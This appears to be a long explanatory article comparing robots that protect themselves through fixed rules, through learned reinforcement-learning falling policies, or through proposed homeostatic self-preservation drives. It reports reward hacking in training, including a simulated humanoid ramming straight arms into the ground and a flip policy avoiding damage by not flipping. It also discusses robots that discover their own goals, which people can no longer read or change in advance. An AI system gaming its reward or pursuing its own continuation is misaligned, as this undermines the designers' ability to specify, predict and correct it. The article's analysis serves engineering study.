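# Robots that learn to protect themselves: are they safer or less predictable than robots with fixed rules?

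## Fixed rules, learned behaviour and discovered goals

Self-protection in robotics is behaviour that prevents or limits damage to the robot itself, such as keeping its balance, backing away from heat, or falling in a way that breaks less of it. For a long time, engineers wrote rules for how the robot should respond to danger. More recently, they have let robots learn protective movements by practising in simulation. The neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, proposed going further and making self-preservation the goal from which a robot's other goals develop. People disagree about whether such robots would be safer or only harder to predict, and the disagreement is difficult to follow without distinguishing between quite different machines that all protect themselves.

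### A push from behind

If a trolley hits a humanoid robot from behind as it walks across a workshop, the robot may start to topple forwards. *Direction-changing fall control of humanoid robots* (Goswami, Yun and colleagues, 2013) puts the fall time of a full-sized humanoid after a mild push at about 800 to 900 milliseconds, and many falls are quicker. An operator can do little in that time, so any protection must already be in the robot's software.

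The simplest option is a fixed rule, a response that a designer writes and that experience does not change. NAO, a table-top humanoid, has one for falls. Maxtronics' documentation page *Fall manager* describes how the software compares the robot's centre of mass with its support polygon, the patch of floor that its feet span. Once the centre of mass leaves that patch, the fall manager takes priority over every other movement. It sends the arms and pelvis to a stored configuration that depends on the direction of the fall (front, back, left or right), then switches off joint stiffness so that the joints give on impact. B-Human's *Falling*, which documents the software of a robot-football team, describes a similar rule. Its trigger also requires the centre of mass to be moving away from the polygon, and it has separate stored motions for front, back and side falls. With a rule like this, the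 robot in the workshop would go into the same forward-fall pose as last time, whatever was lying in front of it.

The robot could instead run a learned policy. A policy maps what a robot senses to what it does, so NAO's rule is also a policy, a very short one that a person wrote. A learned policy comes from training against a score and is usually a neural network with far too many numbers for anyone to set by hand. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Lyu and Wang, 2025) trains one for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid with 29 controllable joints. Fifty times a second, the network takes in the body's tilt and rotation, each joint's position and speed, and its own previous command, and outputs a target position for every joint.

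Their method, reinforcement learning, trains a network by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. After each action in the simulator, a formula calculates the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to higher total rewards become more likely. The training looks for the policy with the largest expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ), where R is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and the discount γ, typically a little below one, makes later rewards count for slightly less than early ones. In the G1's case, R consists of nine penalties. Some are for force on the head, torso and pelvis, and some are for joints that run hard into their end stops or motors that strain past their limits. None specifies a posture. In training, the simulated robots learned to fall with their arms bent into a triangle that spreads the impact, and a real G1 did the same when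 a researcher pushed it over. The robot in the workshop would therefore land in a posture it had learned in pursuit of an aim set by people.

A robot trained to earn a reward can score well in a way its designer did not want, which engineers call reward hacking. In early attempts, Shi and colleagues rewarded a simulated robot directly for bracing with its arms. It drove its arms straight into the ground, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints.

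Staying intact could also be a robot's own goal, but none of the humanoids above works that way, so this discussion relies on proposals. Self-preservation is the goal of continuing to exist and function, and self-protection is only one expression of it. The proposals draw on homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps internal quantities such as energy or temperature within the range it needs. A homeostatic robot might have a set point (a value it tries to hold) for battery charge and another for motor temperature. A fall would matter because damage pushes such quantities out of range or removes the means of restoring them.

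In the half-second or so before impact, this robot might look much like the G1, but it would differ more before and after the push. In the real trial, Shi and colleagues ran an ordinary walking policy and switched to the falling policy as the researcher pushed, so the robot's learned self-protection affected only the fall. A drive to stay intact would also affect its walking. The robot might learn to stay out of the workshop while trolleys are moving, or to abandon an errand when its battery runs low. Those would be discovered goals, which a system comes to pursue through learning or evolution without anyone having stated them. The G1's nine penalties express a designed goal, meaning one that people stated.

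### The robot's safety and people's safety

All of this concerns damage to the robot, but a robot that falls without damaging itself can still injure someone. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, gives the average current humanoid as 163 cm tall and 66 kg, and warns that a robot of that size may trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person when it falls.

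Goswami and colleagues treat limiting damage to a falling robot and limiting damage to its surroundings as separate goals. In open space, the robot should limit the harm to itself, but if people or fragile objects are within reach, avoiding them comes first. The two goals can conflict, because the fall that avoids bystanders may not be the one that damages the robot least. To test the second case, they placed three dolls in front of a NAO robot, filling three of the four 45-degree sectors there, and a mechanical pusher struck the robot from behind. By choosing where to step and shifting its limbs as it toppled, the robot fell into the empty sector, and it did so again when the experimenters rearranged the dolls.

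The two goals often coincide. An industrial arm bolted to the floor can cut its power in an emergency, but *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a humanoid cannot. A walking robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a system in which the stop command brings the robot to a standing halt with its motors still on, which protects both the robot and the people nearby.

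A robot's goal of staying upright can conflict with the goal of keeping people safe when it needs something to hold on to. In *First do not fall*, Anne, Dalin and colleagues (2022) trained a network to choose where on the nearest wall a damaged humanoid should put its hand. In simulation, this prevented more than three quarters of the avoidable falls. In *RecoverFormer*, Liu (2026) defines a reward for recovering from pushes that includes a bonus whenever a hand touches a surface that opposes the fall. No term in the stated reward refers to people, so a shoulder in the right place would earn the same bonus as a handrail. A robot that stayed upright by grabbing a bystander would score well even if the bystander fell.

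This is an inference from the formula, and nobody has observed it. Liu's tests took place in simulation, with walls and without people. The bonus also applies only in walled or cluttered scenes, while the policy Liu tested had trained on an open floor, so it is unclear whether or how much the bonus shaped that policy. The example does show that a reward can be a sensible description of not falling and still contain nothing that counts against grabbing a person.

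Rules designed by engineers can have the same omission. *Reactive Humanoid Multi-Contact Using Learned Stability Models* (McCrory, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that lets a real humanoid brace a hand against a nearby surface after a push. A depth camera finds flat surfaces, and in about ten milliseconds the planner scores candidate spots by how much control over its balance the robot would gain from each. Engineers designed that scoring, and it takes no account of who is standing beside the wall. Similarly, NAO's stored poses depend only on the direction of the fall. In any of these robots, someone has to add protection for people deliberately. ISO's international safety standard for self-balancing robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is still a committee draft and applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict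 its access, so it does not cover most passers-by.

### Three questions to ask of any system

"Self-protecting" is too broad a term for robots that differ this much, and "learning" is only slightly better. It helps to ask separately who set the goal, who worked out how to achieve it, and whether the robot stops learning before it enters service.

People set the goal for NAO and for the G1, but a homeostatic agent would get only its first goal from people and develop the rest itself. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, 2025) outlines an agent whose designers give it a drive to avoid states from which it could never act again. The paper argues that an agent that has to persist for a long time among others would come to keep its options open, and eventually to protect other agents' ability to act,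 without anyone having specified either aim. This is a research framework that has not yet been built into a robot, and whether care for others would really follow is a separate question from how to classify the agent.

NAO and the G1 differ in their means, since a programmer chose NAO's poses and training found the G1's triangle. Many systems combine programming and training. McCrory and colleagues chose the bracing strategy themselves, and use neural networks in their planner only to estimate quickly what a slower calculation would have returned. Most humanoids respond to an emergency stop with a fixed manoeuvre, whether or not it can succeed from the robot's current state. The system in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) instead has a learned policy for coming to a halt and two learned estimates of whether a halt is still possible. If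 either estimate crosses a threshold, a rule written by the designers switches the robot to simple damping, in which the joints resist motion and the robot goes down without trying to balance.

All the trained humanoids mentioned so far run a frozen policy, a learned policy that no longer changes once the robot is in service. Two robots running Liu's network may still move differently from the same pose, because the network takes in the last full second of sensor readings and their recent histories may differ. But the mapping from sensor readings to movements is fixed, so a tester can examine the same network that will later run. Christov-Moore and colleagues instead want agents that keep learning for as long as they operate in open-ended environments. Open-ended learning keeps producing new behaviours, with no fixed end point or list of tasks. A robot that learns this way may leave the test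 hall with one policy and have another a year later.

The table applies the questions to six systems. The first is an industrial arm with a protective stop, an automatic halt triggered by a safety device such as a light curtain. The stop is about as simple as a fixed rule can be, and it mainly protects the people around the arm.

| System | Who set the goal? | Who found the means? | Does learning stop before service? |
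|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm with a protective stop | Designers | Designers | It never learns |
| NAO's fall manager, as Maxtronics describes it | Designers | Designers | It never learns |
| Bracing planner of McCrory and colleagues | Designers | Designers; networks supply a fast estimate of stability | Yes |
| Emergency stop of Long and colleagues | Designers | Training, with a designed rule for giving up | Yes |
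| Falling policy of Shi and colleagues | Designers, as nine penalties | Training | Yes |
| Homeostatic agent of Christov-Moore and colleagues (proposed) | Designers set the drive to persist; the agent arrives at further goals | The agent | No |

The answers in a row do not have to go together. An engineer could train a homeostatic agent and then freeze it with the goals it had discovered. The G1's falling policy could keep learning in service from the same nine penalties, and its goal would still be designed. Objecting to robots that keep changing is therefore different from objecting to robots that find their own goals, although both objections can be raised against the homeostatic agent in the last row.

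People mostly argue about the last row. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* reports Man and Damasio's hope that a robot concerned with its own survival would solve problems it had not been programmed to solve, with goals and values "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed". The same article mentions Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which rank a robot's protection of itself below protecting and obeying humans, and suggests that people may need some protection from self-protecting robots. Those who prefer designed goals want to be able to read a goal, argue about it and change it before the robot moves, whereas they would have to infer a discovered goal from the robot's behaviour. A robot that learns may cope with situations that nobody thought of when writing fixed rules, but people know less in advance about how it will do so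 and, if it finds its own goals, about what it will be trying to achieve.

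## Self-protection by fixed rules

A fixed rule for self-protection usually compares a measurement with a number that an engineer chose. A joint limit might use the angle of the robot's elbow, and the controller cuts short any command that would drive the elbow into its end stop. A torque limit caps how hard a motor may push, so that a jammed gripper does not strip its own gears. Motors heat up under load, so a temperature limit reduces the current to a hot motor and switches it off if it keeps heating. Under a simple recharging rule, the robot leaves its work and drives to the dock when the battery falls to perhaps 20 per cent.

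To detect collisions, a controller can use the arm's weight, position and speed to calculate how much torque each joint should need for a movement, then compare that with the torque the joint is producing. If the two differ by more than a set margin, something is probably in the way and the robot stops. A narrow margin makes the arm stop whenever it lifts a heavier box than expected, but a wide one lets it hit obstacles harder before it stops.

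### Reflexes and protective stops

Rules like these often have to act before the software that plans the robot's tasks has finished calculating. Engineers therefore put them in a reflex layer, which runs more often than the planner and can override it, as NAO's fall manager does when the robot tips over. *Neurocomputational Mechanisms for Adaptive Self-Preservative Robot Behaviour* (Navarro Guerrero, 2016) describes a similar arrangement in animals, whose defences are nested control loops that range from simple reflexes to complex behaviour involving the cortex. It gives a speed of 4 to 35 metres per second for signals in the nerve fibres that detect mechanical damage, so a signal needs roughly 30 to 250 milliseconds to travel one metre. A withdrawal reflex saves time because the spinal cord can start the movement before the brain has processed the signal.

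Industry has worked out the protective stop more carefully than any other rule. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a study by Siemens engineers, describes one for a Unitree G1 that carries small cubes between two stations on a conveyor. A light curtain covers the open side of the work area. If a person or the robot interrupts its beams, or someone presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends the robot a stop command. The stop latches, so the robot stays still until an operator has cleared the opening and acknowledged the stop at a panel. If the radio link fails, a timer runs out and the robot also stops.

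An inspector can examine each link in this chain separately. The usual measure is how many times per hour a part would fail in a way that disables the protection. For comparison, the Siemens study cites a reference design for an ordinary emergency stop, in which the safety processor contributes 2 such failures per billion hours, the input module 1 and the output module 2. The part of the system that decides to stop therefore has 5 dangerous failures per billion hours, or one in about 23,000 years of continuous running.

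A fixed rule does not always have a known reliability figure. The engineers also gave the G1 an obstacle stop that uses a laser scanner on the robot, but they left it out of their safety case because nobody had established how reliable it was or whether it would fail independently of everything else. Still, a written rule makes it easier to start testing, because the tester can heat the motor, block the arm or break the light beam knowing in advance what the robot should do.

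A robot may trigger several rules at once. Twenty rules need twenty tests if each acts alone, but they form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations.

### When two rules pull against each other

*Runaround* (Asimov, 1942) is a story about two rules that conflict. Its robots obey three laws: they may not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction, they must obey orders unless this conflicts with the First Law, and they must protect their own existence unless this conflicts with either of the other laws. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to a pool of selenium 17 miles away. Hours later it has not returned, and their tracking shows it circling the pool.

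In Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", an engineer orders a robot named Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. He gives the order casually, so its pull on Speedy is weak. Speedy is expensive, so its manufacturer has strengthened the Third Law, which requires a robot to protect itself. Carbon monoxide near the pool would corrode Speedy's iron body. As Speedy approaches, the push away from danger grows until it equals the pull of the order.

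Asimov gives no figures for these strengths, but invented ones show how the robot gets stuck. Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength of 1, and the danger pushes it away with a strength of 400/d², where d is the distance from the pool in metres. The two balance when 400/d² = 1, so d = 20. At 40 metres the push is only 0.25, so the robot moves closer. At 10 metres the push is 4, so it backs away. Both strengths are the same all around the 20-metre circle, so the robot can keep moving around it indefinitely.

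The engineers first try to drive Speedy out of its circle by producing more carbon monoxide. Speedy retreats, then drifts back as the gas disperses. In the example, quadrupling the danger moves the balance to 1,600/d² = 1, or 40 metres. For a danger of strength k and an order of strength p, the robot settles at d = √(k/p), so changing either number only moves the circle. This depends on the push away from the pool growing without limit as the robot gets closer. If the push levelled off, a strong enough order would outweigh it everywhere and the circle would disappear.

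One of the engineers finally breaks the deadlock by walking out into deadly sunlight. The First Law overrides everything else, so Speedy comes to fetch him. An older, clumsier robot comes too, and it keeps coming when he orders it to stop. The First Law's priority lets it resolve any conflict, but also means that nobody can order a robot to disregard it.

As the laws are worded, Speedy should never have got stuck, because any order overrides the Third Law. He got stuck because his brain treats the laws as strengths that add and subtract. A strict ranking would have stopped him circling, but it would also have sent a very expensive robot to corrode over a casual request for selenium. The designer has to choose between weighing the rules, which can produce a stalemate, and ranking them strictly, which can sacrifice a valuable robot for a minor order.

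The arithmetic in the short story applies to any machine that adds opposing drives together, though the story is not evidence of how often real robots get stuck. A common method of steering mobile robots adds a pull towards the destination to a push away from each obstacle. Robots that use it can stall where the pull and the pushes cancel out, so engineers have to add some way of escaping. They would not find this problem by testing the pull and the pushes separately.

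### More dangers than responses

Rules that never conflict may still be too few for the dangers the robot meets. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby worked out a limit on what any regulator can do with a given number of responses, which he called the law of requisite variety. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) sets it out as a table in which each row is a disturbance, each column is a response, and each cell gives the resulting outcome. In the invented example below, each letter stands for a different outcome.

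| Disturbance | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t | s | u |
| 2 | s | v | t |
| 3 | u | t | s |
| 4 | v | u | w |

The law assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the regulator always gave the same response, each disturbance would lead to a different outcome. Suppose the goal is outcome s every time. The regulator can get s by answering disturbance 1 with B, disturbance 2 with A and disturbance 3 with C. Because s has then appeared once in every column, it cannot appear again, and disturbance 4 must lead to a different outcome.

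The same reasoning works for a table of any size. With c responses, the table has c columns, and an outcome can appear only once in each, so at most c disturbances can share it. If there are r disturbances, at least r/c different outcomes must remain, whatever responses the regulator chooses. A robot that meets 1,000 kinds of disturbance with 10 responses is left with at least 100 different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, the robot can achieve it for at most 10 of the 1,000 disturbances.

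Ashby also writes the law in logarithms, as V_O ≥ V_D − V_R, where V_O, V_D and V_R are the varieties of the outcomes, the disturbances and the regulator's responses. In the example, the disturbances have a variety of about 9.97 bits and the responses 3.32, which leaves at least 6.64 bits, or 100 outcomes, as before. This is a theorem about tables, so no new motor or computer can overturn it, but it applies to a particular robot only if the condition holds.

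A robot often doesn't need a separate response for each disturbance. Heylighen and Joslyn raise this objection in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, with the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment just by increasing or decreasing its rate of random movement. They also describe buffering, which reduces variety without matching a response to each disturbance. A padded shell on a robot does something similar, since it prevents damage from many different light knocks. Ashby had allowed for this. If one response can produce the same outcome for up to k disturbances, the minimum number of outcomes falls from r/c to r/(kc), where r is the number of disturbances and c is the number of responses. With k = 100, 1,000 disturbances and 10 responses could in principle lead to a single outcome.

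Fixed rules work best when they have the same result in many situations. Stopping an industrial arm is a good example, because an arm at rest is usually harmless whatever it was doing before. A rule that sends a robot to recharge at a set battery level is less dependable, because 20 per cent may be plenty for a robot beside its dock but too little for one at the far end of a warehouse.

Navarro Guerrero describes a harder case, the EcoBots, which are experimental robots powered by microbes that digest organic matter. He concludes from experiments with them that a simple energy threshold is not enough, because the robot must also keep the microbes' temperature, acidity and water within range, and the systems that do this also use energy. More generally, he argues that designers find it increasingly difficult to foresee every variation in a robot's working environment, and that building a response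 to each one they do foresee costs too much.

He takes this as a reason for robots to learn. Ashby's law alone does not support that conclusion, because it applies to the number of responses, whatever their source. A learned policy with ten possible responses has the same limit as ten written rules. A written formula can also produce a different response to every push, as the bracing planner of McCrory and colleagues does when it scores places for the robot's hand. Learning is one way to get more responses than anyone has time to write, but some of them may be bad.

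### A safe stop for an arm drops a humanoid

Conventional machine safety treats the unpowered state as the safe one, but a balancing robot falls over when it loses power. The Siemens engineers call this problem the fail-passive gap. A fixed rule that cuts the power therefore suits a bolted-down arm but creates a hazard if an engineer copies it to a walking robot.

Industrial standards already allow for gentler stops. *Robot Safety Standards & Functional Safety*, a set of anonymous engineering notes, describes three categories of stop. Category 0 removes power immediately, category 1 slows the machine to a halt and then removes power, and category 2 halts it with the power still on. The Siemens study tentatively compares the G1's standing halt to category 1, but does not specify whether or when the power goes off. A robot that needs its motors running to stay upright seems closer to category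 2.

A gentler stop is safe only if the robot carries it out correctly. The reference design for the ordinary emergency stop ends with a pair of contactors, heavy switches that disconnect the motors. The humanoid's system has no contactors and relies instead on a program on the G1's onboard computer, which is not safety-rated hardware, and on the policy that keeps the robot balanced. The engineers could assess the light curtain and the safety controller by established methods, but they had no failure rate for the robot's part in the stop.

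Whether the robot can stop safely also depends on when the stop command arrives. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* defines V(x) as the probability that a robot told to stop in state x will reach a stable standing pose within a time limit, without falling, hitting something it must not hit or exceeding a joint limit. The designers choose a threshold, such as 0.95, and count a state as stoppable only if V(x) is at least that high. The same robot, given the same command, might meet the threshold when standing on both feet but not in mid-stride.

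The researchers estimate these chances by starting a simulation from states recorded on the real robot and testing whether the stop succeeds. Even a policy trained to stop the robot does not work from every state. Long and colleagues started a simulated G1 from 179,650 states taken from motion-capture recordings outside its training data, and it stopped successfully in 96.4 per cent of cases, leaving roughly 6,500 failures. The starting states were chosen to be a hard test, so the figure is not an estimate of how often a stop would fail in a factory.

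Cutting the power was attractive because one response covered nearly everything, but that advantage is gone for robots on two legs. Engineers could instead write separate stopping rules for each phase of a stride, each load and each kind of floor. The industry has been slow to find a replacement for the power cut. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* reports that Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, complained in a talk that humanoids lacked even a basic red-button emergency stop.

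### Why animals have built-in defences

Despite these weaknesses, animals have evolved to rely heavily on ready-made defences. The psychologist Robert Bolles gave the classic explanation in *Species-specific defense reactions and avoidance learning* (1970), and Fanselow (2018) restates and updates it in *The role of learning in threat imminence and defensive behaviors*. Trial and error works when an animal can survive its errors. An animal that tries an ineffective response to a predator will probably not get a second attempt, so its first response must already be good enough.

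Bolles called these responses, such as freezing and fleeing, species-specific defence reactions. On his account, fear restricts an animal to a small set of these reactions, and experience does little to shape them. The restriction is useful because an animal about to die has no time to experiment. The reactions also belong to a species with its own body and enemies, so an excellent defence for one body can be wrong for another. This fits what happened with the robots and the power cut.

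Bolles's argument doesn't explain how an animal recognises danger, and later research has found much more learning in that step. Fanselow argues that the defensive responses are innate, but that animals learn very quickly what should trigger them, by associating a sight, sound or place with something harmful. One experience can be enough for this learning. Many researchers had assumed that animals are born with their fears, partly because rats freeze the first time they meet a cat, but Fanselow thinks this is mostly a mistake.

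His clearest evidence comes from electric shocks. Rats freeze after their first shock, apparently because they have learned to fear the box, though the freezing looks like an inborn reaction to pain. A rat shocked as soon as it enters the box does not freeze afterwards, because it needs some time in the box first. Rats that meet a cat at the moment they enter a chamber do not freeze either.

Studies of monkeys support the same conclusion but also complicate it. The psychologist Mineka found that wild-born rhesus macaques were terrified of snakes and laboratory-born ones were not, though young monkeys quickly acquired the fear by watching an adult. Mineka then edited video so that the adult seemed to be reacting to either a snake or a flower. The watching monkeys readily learned to fear the snake but hardly learned to fear the flower. So they were born ready to learn a fear of snakes, though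 not with the fear itself. In a study of squirrel monkeys, however, laboratory-reared animals that had eaten live insects feared snakes as much as wild-born ones did, which is difficult to explain as simple learning about snakes.

Fanselow also cites an experiment in which a motorised Lego robot, the "robogator", surged at rats as they looked for food. The rats defended themselves on the first encounter. Fanselow concludes that they must have learned the threat on the spot, since evolution cannot have prepared them for a Lego robot. That conclusion seems hasty, because an inborn reaction to anything large that rushes forward would produce the same behaviour without any learning about this robot.

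In his account, learning plays a larger role when danger is distant. Rats that have to feed in a risky place change their meal pattern so that they are exposed less often but still eat enough. Once a predator is present, built-in reactions such as freezing replace this flexible behaviour, and around the moment of contact the rats make violent, unpredictable escape movements. Some robot designs similarly use learning to recognise danger and fixed reflexes to respond at the last moment.

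The strength of Bolles's argument for robots depends on how much harm a mistake does. Animals have to learn among real predators, whereas a humanoid can practise falling in simulation without breaking anything. When Shi and colleagues pushed over a G1, it used a response that training had already refined in simulated falls. Such a robot has practised before it first meets the real danger, so the case for writing its response by hand is much weaker. The argument still holds for dangers that the simulator leaves out, and for robots that keep experimenting in service, where a failed attempt can wreck the robot or hurt someone nearby.

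## Learned ways of avoiding damage

A robot can learn on its own how to avoid damage by practicing in simulation, but its designers still have to define damage. In the falling study by Shi and colleagues, the nine penalties define it.

### From nine penalties to a bent arm

Three of the penalties cover the whole body. One grows with the speed of the robot's base, one with the force on the head, torso and pelvis, and one with the force on any part, though the ankles count for less because a standing robot's feet always press on the floor. Four more penalize a joint for moving further outwards at the end of its range, being past that range, coming close to its motor's maximum torque, and using a lot of torque in general. The remaining two penalties discourage sudden changes in the commands and in the joints' speeds.

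Penalty weights range from 29 for moving a joint past its range to 0.0002 for sudden changes in joint speed. The weights multiply quantities in different units, so a larger weight does not mean a higher priority. Together, they determine how much strain on an elbow is worth accepting to protect the head.

None of the nine terms refers to bracing. Shi and colleagues had tried rewarding it directly, which produced the robot that rammed its straight arms into the ground. A bonus for bracing rewards one method of avoiding damage, and a robot can earn it with a straight arm that passes the impact into the elbow and shoulder. Under the final reward, using the arms helps only if it reduces the total penalty, which includes force on the arms themselves.

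Most of the other rewards the researchers tried also led to reward hacking. Training produced the bent arm without anyone describing it, but only after people had rejected earlier rewards based on their results.

The training became harder over time. The simulator pushed the robot with 50 to 350 newtons at the start and 150 to 850 by the end. The pushes came from any direction and landed on the head, torso or pelvis. The robot also began its falls moving faster and with its waist and arms in more awkward positions, and in some runs a leg motor failed. An untrained robot probably hits the ground hard after an 850-newton push whatever it does, so it would learn little from starting with pushes that strong.

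Besides bending its arms into the triangle, the robot learned to spread its legs. This lowers its centre of mass and keeps it from sliding or rolling.

### What the new policy had to beat

Shi and colleagues tested the result in 162 simulated situations. In 72 of them, the robot stood still and was pushed with a force of 350, 550 or 750 newtons from one of eight directions on one of three body parts. In another 72, it was walking at one of three speeds when a 750-newton push came, again from one of eight directions on one of three body parts. In the last 18, one of six motors in its left leg failed while it walked at one of the three speeds. Each situation was repeated about 100 times, for roughly 16,000 runs per controller.

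Shi and colleagues compared the falling policy with three alternatives. The first was the ordinary policy for standing and walking. In the second, the motors produced no torque, so the robot went limp. In the third, the motors kept driving the robot toward its default pose throughout the fall. This third method is a very simple fixed rule, which they call passive control even though the motors are on.

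The limp robot did worst on all three measures: contact force, the kinetic energy of the body parts, and how hard the joints ran into their end stops. The new policy did best on the first two, but holding the default pose did best on the third, loading the end stops slightly less than the new policy did. Shi and colleagues take the new policy's higher load as a sign that the robot was using those joints to resist the fall. That seems plausible, but the extra load still wears the joints.

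The ordinary walking policy, which was also learned, did worse than the fixed pose on both contact force and end-stop loading. Its training did not cover falling, and it presumably kept producing walking motions after the robot could no longer walk. A learned policy can therefore protect a robot less well than a simple fixed rule if it was trained for a different task.

Compared with the fixed pose, the new policy also directed a smaller share of the contact force to the head, torso and pelvis, and a larger share to the wrists. The waist joint took more of the end-stop loading, which Shi and colleagues say it is strong enough to bear. The pelvis still hit the ground in all three kinds of test, despite the penalty for it.

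### Deciding when to fall

A robot at work has no researcher beside it to switch on the falling policy, so it needs a way to detect when it can no longer stay upright. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to do this. The network monitors the body's tilt, rotation and joint movement while the ordinary controller runs the robot. If it predicts an unavoidable fall, a separate protective policy takes over. This resembles a safety filter, a separate component that blocks or alters a policy's commands, but here the protective policy replaces the ordinary controller entirely.

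The predictor was trained on simulations of a walking G1 robot disturbed by sensor noise, shoves, slips, trips, delayed signals or a mismatch between the robot's body and its model. Each run included one to three of these disturbances. The simulations produced 81,920 trajectories, of which 16,384 were reserved for validation.

Nobody can identify the exact moment when a stumble becomes a fall, so Meng and colleagues left the ambiguous part of each trajectory out of the training. They labelled the first two-thirds of each trajectory "safe" and the last fraction of a second before impact "falling", and discarded everything in between. With a falling window of 0.2 seconds, a run that ends on the ground after 3 seconds would provide 2 seconds of safe examples and 0.2 seconds of falling ones, leaving 0.8 seconds unused.

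With that window, their results table gives a false-alarm rate of 0.06 per cent and an average warning of 0.41 seconds before impact. (Their text attributes the 0.41 seconds to a window of 0.1 seconds, for which the table gives 0.29.) A rate below 0.1 per cent sounds negligible, but it depends on what one counts. They define it as the fraction of stable *states* that the predictor mistakes for falling. A state is a single time step, and the predictor runs 50 times a second:

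- 50 steps a second × 3,600 seconds = 180,000 steps an hour
- 180,000 × 0.0006 = 108 false alarms an hour, or one every 33 seconds

If the 0.06 per cent instead referred to whole ten-second walks, there would be one false alarm in about 1,670 walks, or one every 4.6 hours of walking. If the rate is per step, a ten-second walk has 500 steps that could each raise a false alarm, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.9994⁵⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent.

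This calculation is surely too pessimistic, because it treats every step as independent. Consecutive states are similar, so errors should come in runs, and a run of 25 wrong steps would interrupt the robot only once. If runs of that length were typical, the estimate would fall from 108 interruptions an hour to about four. The safe examples also came from robots that the simulator was disturbing, and undisturbed walking should be easier to recognise as safe. On the real robot, the predictor raised no false alarms in controlled push tests. But even four interruptions an hour would be far too many for a robot at work, because each would make it drop to the floor while it was walking normally. The published rate is not enough to work out how often this would happen.

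A later study, *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026), counts false alarms by whole episode, which is more useful. Ju, Liu and colleagues retrained predictors of the SafeFall type on simulated front flips and set the threshold so that at most 1 per cent of stable episodes caused a false alarm. These predictors detected between 79 and 86 per cent of falls, and the team's own new predictor detected about 92 per cent. The figures are weak evidence of how SafeFall would perform during ordinary walking, because flips are much more violent and the comparison comes from a competing team.

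Ju and colleagues also let the robot abandon a flip and land on its feet, instead of either carrying on or falling. In simulation with random disturbances, the robot's head hit the ground in 27.7 per cent of episodes under the ordinary flipping policy and in 1.6 per cent under the full system. Successful flips dropped from 62.1 to 59.6 per cent because the system sometimes abandoned flips that would have worked. On a real LimX Oli humanoid, where the experimenters triggered each policy by hand, the robot landed on its feet in 17 of 19 trials and protected its head and hands during a fall in 12 of 16.

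They tried to replace all this with a single network, rewarded for flipping and penalized for damage. When they trained it from scratch, the robot either cut the flip short without turning upside down or did not flip at all. Although people had set both goals and the balance between them, the robot avoided damage by not completing the flip.

### Expensive heads and cheap elbows

Shi and colleagues thought that a commercial robot could not be allowed to break any part. Meng and colleagues instead weight parts very differently, according to what they cost to replace and how much the robot needs them. Contact force has a weight of 1,000 on the head and hands, 1 on the shanks and shoulders, and 0.5 on the torso, thighs and elbows. Before averaging, one newton of excess force on the head therefore counts as much as 2,000 newtons on the torso. The penalty averages the weighted forces over all the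 parts in contact, then adds 0.3 times the largest. Other terms penalise forces and torques that exceed what the joints can take.

A robot trained with these penalties used the parts with low damage penalties to protect those with high ones. In sideways falls, it turned to land on its torso with its cameras facing up. It braced with its elbows and flipped its hands away from the floor. Sometimes it rotated its waist 180 degrees, which no human could do, so someone copying human falls would be unlikely to suggest it.

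Giving a robot's parts different priorities could lead to different movements. *Robot Crash Course* (Strauch, Müller and colleagues, 2025) trained a two-legged robot at Disney Research whose earlier falls had mostly damaged its head, followed by its shoulders and elbows. It gave protecting the head a weight of 4, the shoulders 3, the elbows 2, and the pelvis and legs 1. The elbows therefore have twice the priority of the legs on the Disney robot, whereas they are among the lowest-priority parts of the G1 in SafeFall. The user can also choose the Disney robot's final pose, and the policy guides the robot softly into it from whatever fall it is in.

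Meng and colleagues report that, in more than 5,000 simulated falls, SafeFall reduced peak contact force by 68.3 per cent, peak joint torque by 78.4 per cent and collisions with vulnerable parts by 99.3 per cent, compared with a robot that keeps running its walking policy until it hits the ground. Shi and colleagues also found this to be a poor way to fall. Simple damping, which Long and colleagues use as the last resort in their emergency stop, is a more demanding comparison.

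| Controller during the fall | Peak contact force (newtons) | Peak joint torque (newton-metres) | Contact with head or hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking policy | 4,036 | 613 | 99% |
| Default pose | 3,132 | 402 | 82% |
| Damping | 3,138 | 304 | 56% |
| SafeFall | 1,279 | 132 | 0.7% |

Force and torque are still about 59 and 57 per cent lower, respectively, than with damping, which is a fixed response.

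On a real G1, the researchers measured a peak impulse (force multiplied by the time it acts) 22.1 per cent lower than with damping. This roughly agrees with the simulation, where impulse fell by 18 per cent on a slightly different measure. A softer landing spreads the same push over a longer time, so it can cut the peak force a great deal without changing the impulse much. However, the large cuts in force and torque have been shown only in simulation.

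SafeFall works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground. Its designers acknowledge that stairs and ledges often cause the worst damage, and that the robot would need vision to deal with them. When they changed the robot's walking style, the protective policy still worked, but they had to retrain the predictor. A company that updated its robot's walking software might have to do the same, or the predictor could become unreliable even though the robot appeared to walk better.

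### Learning from people who fall on purpose

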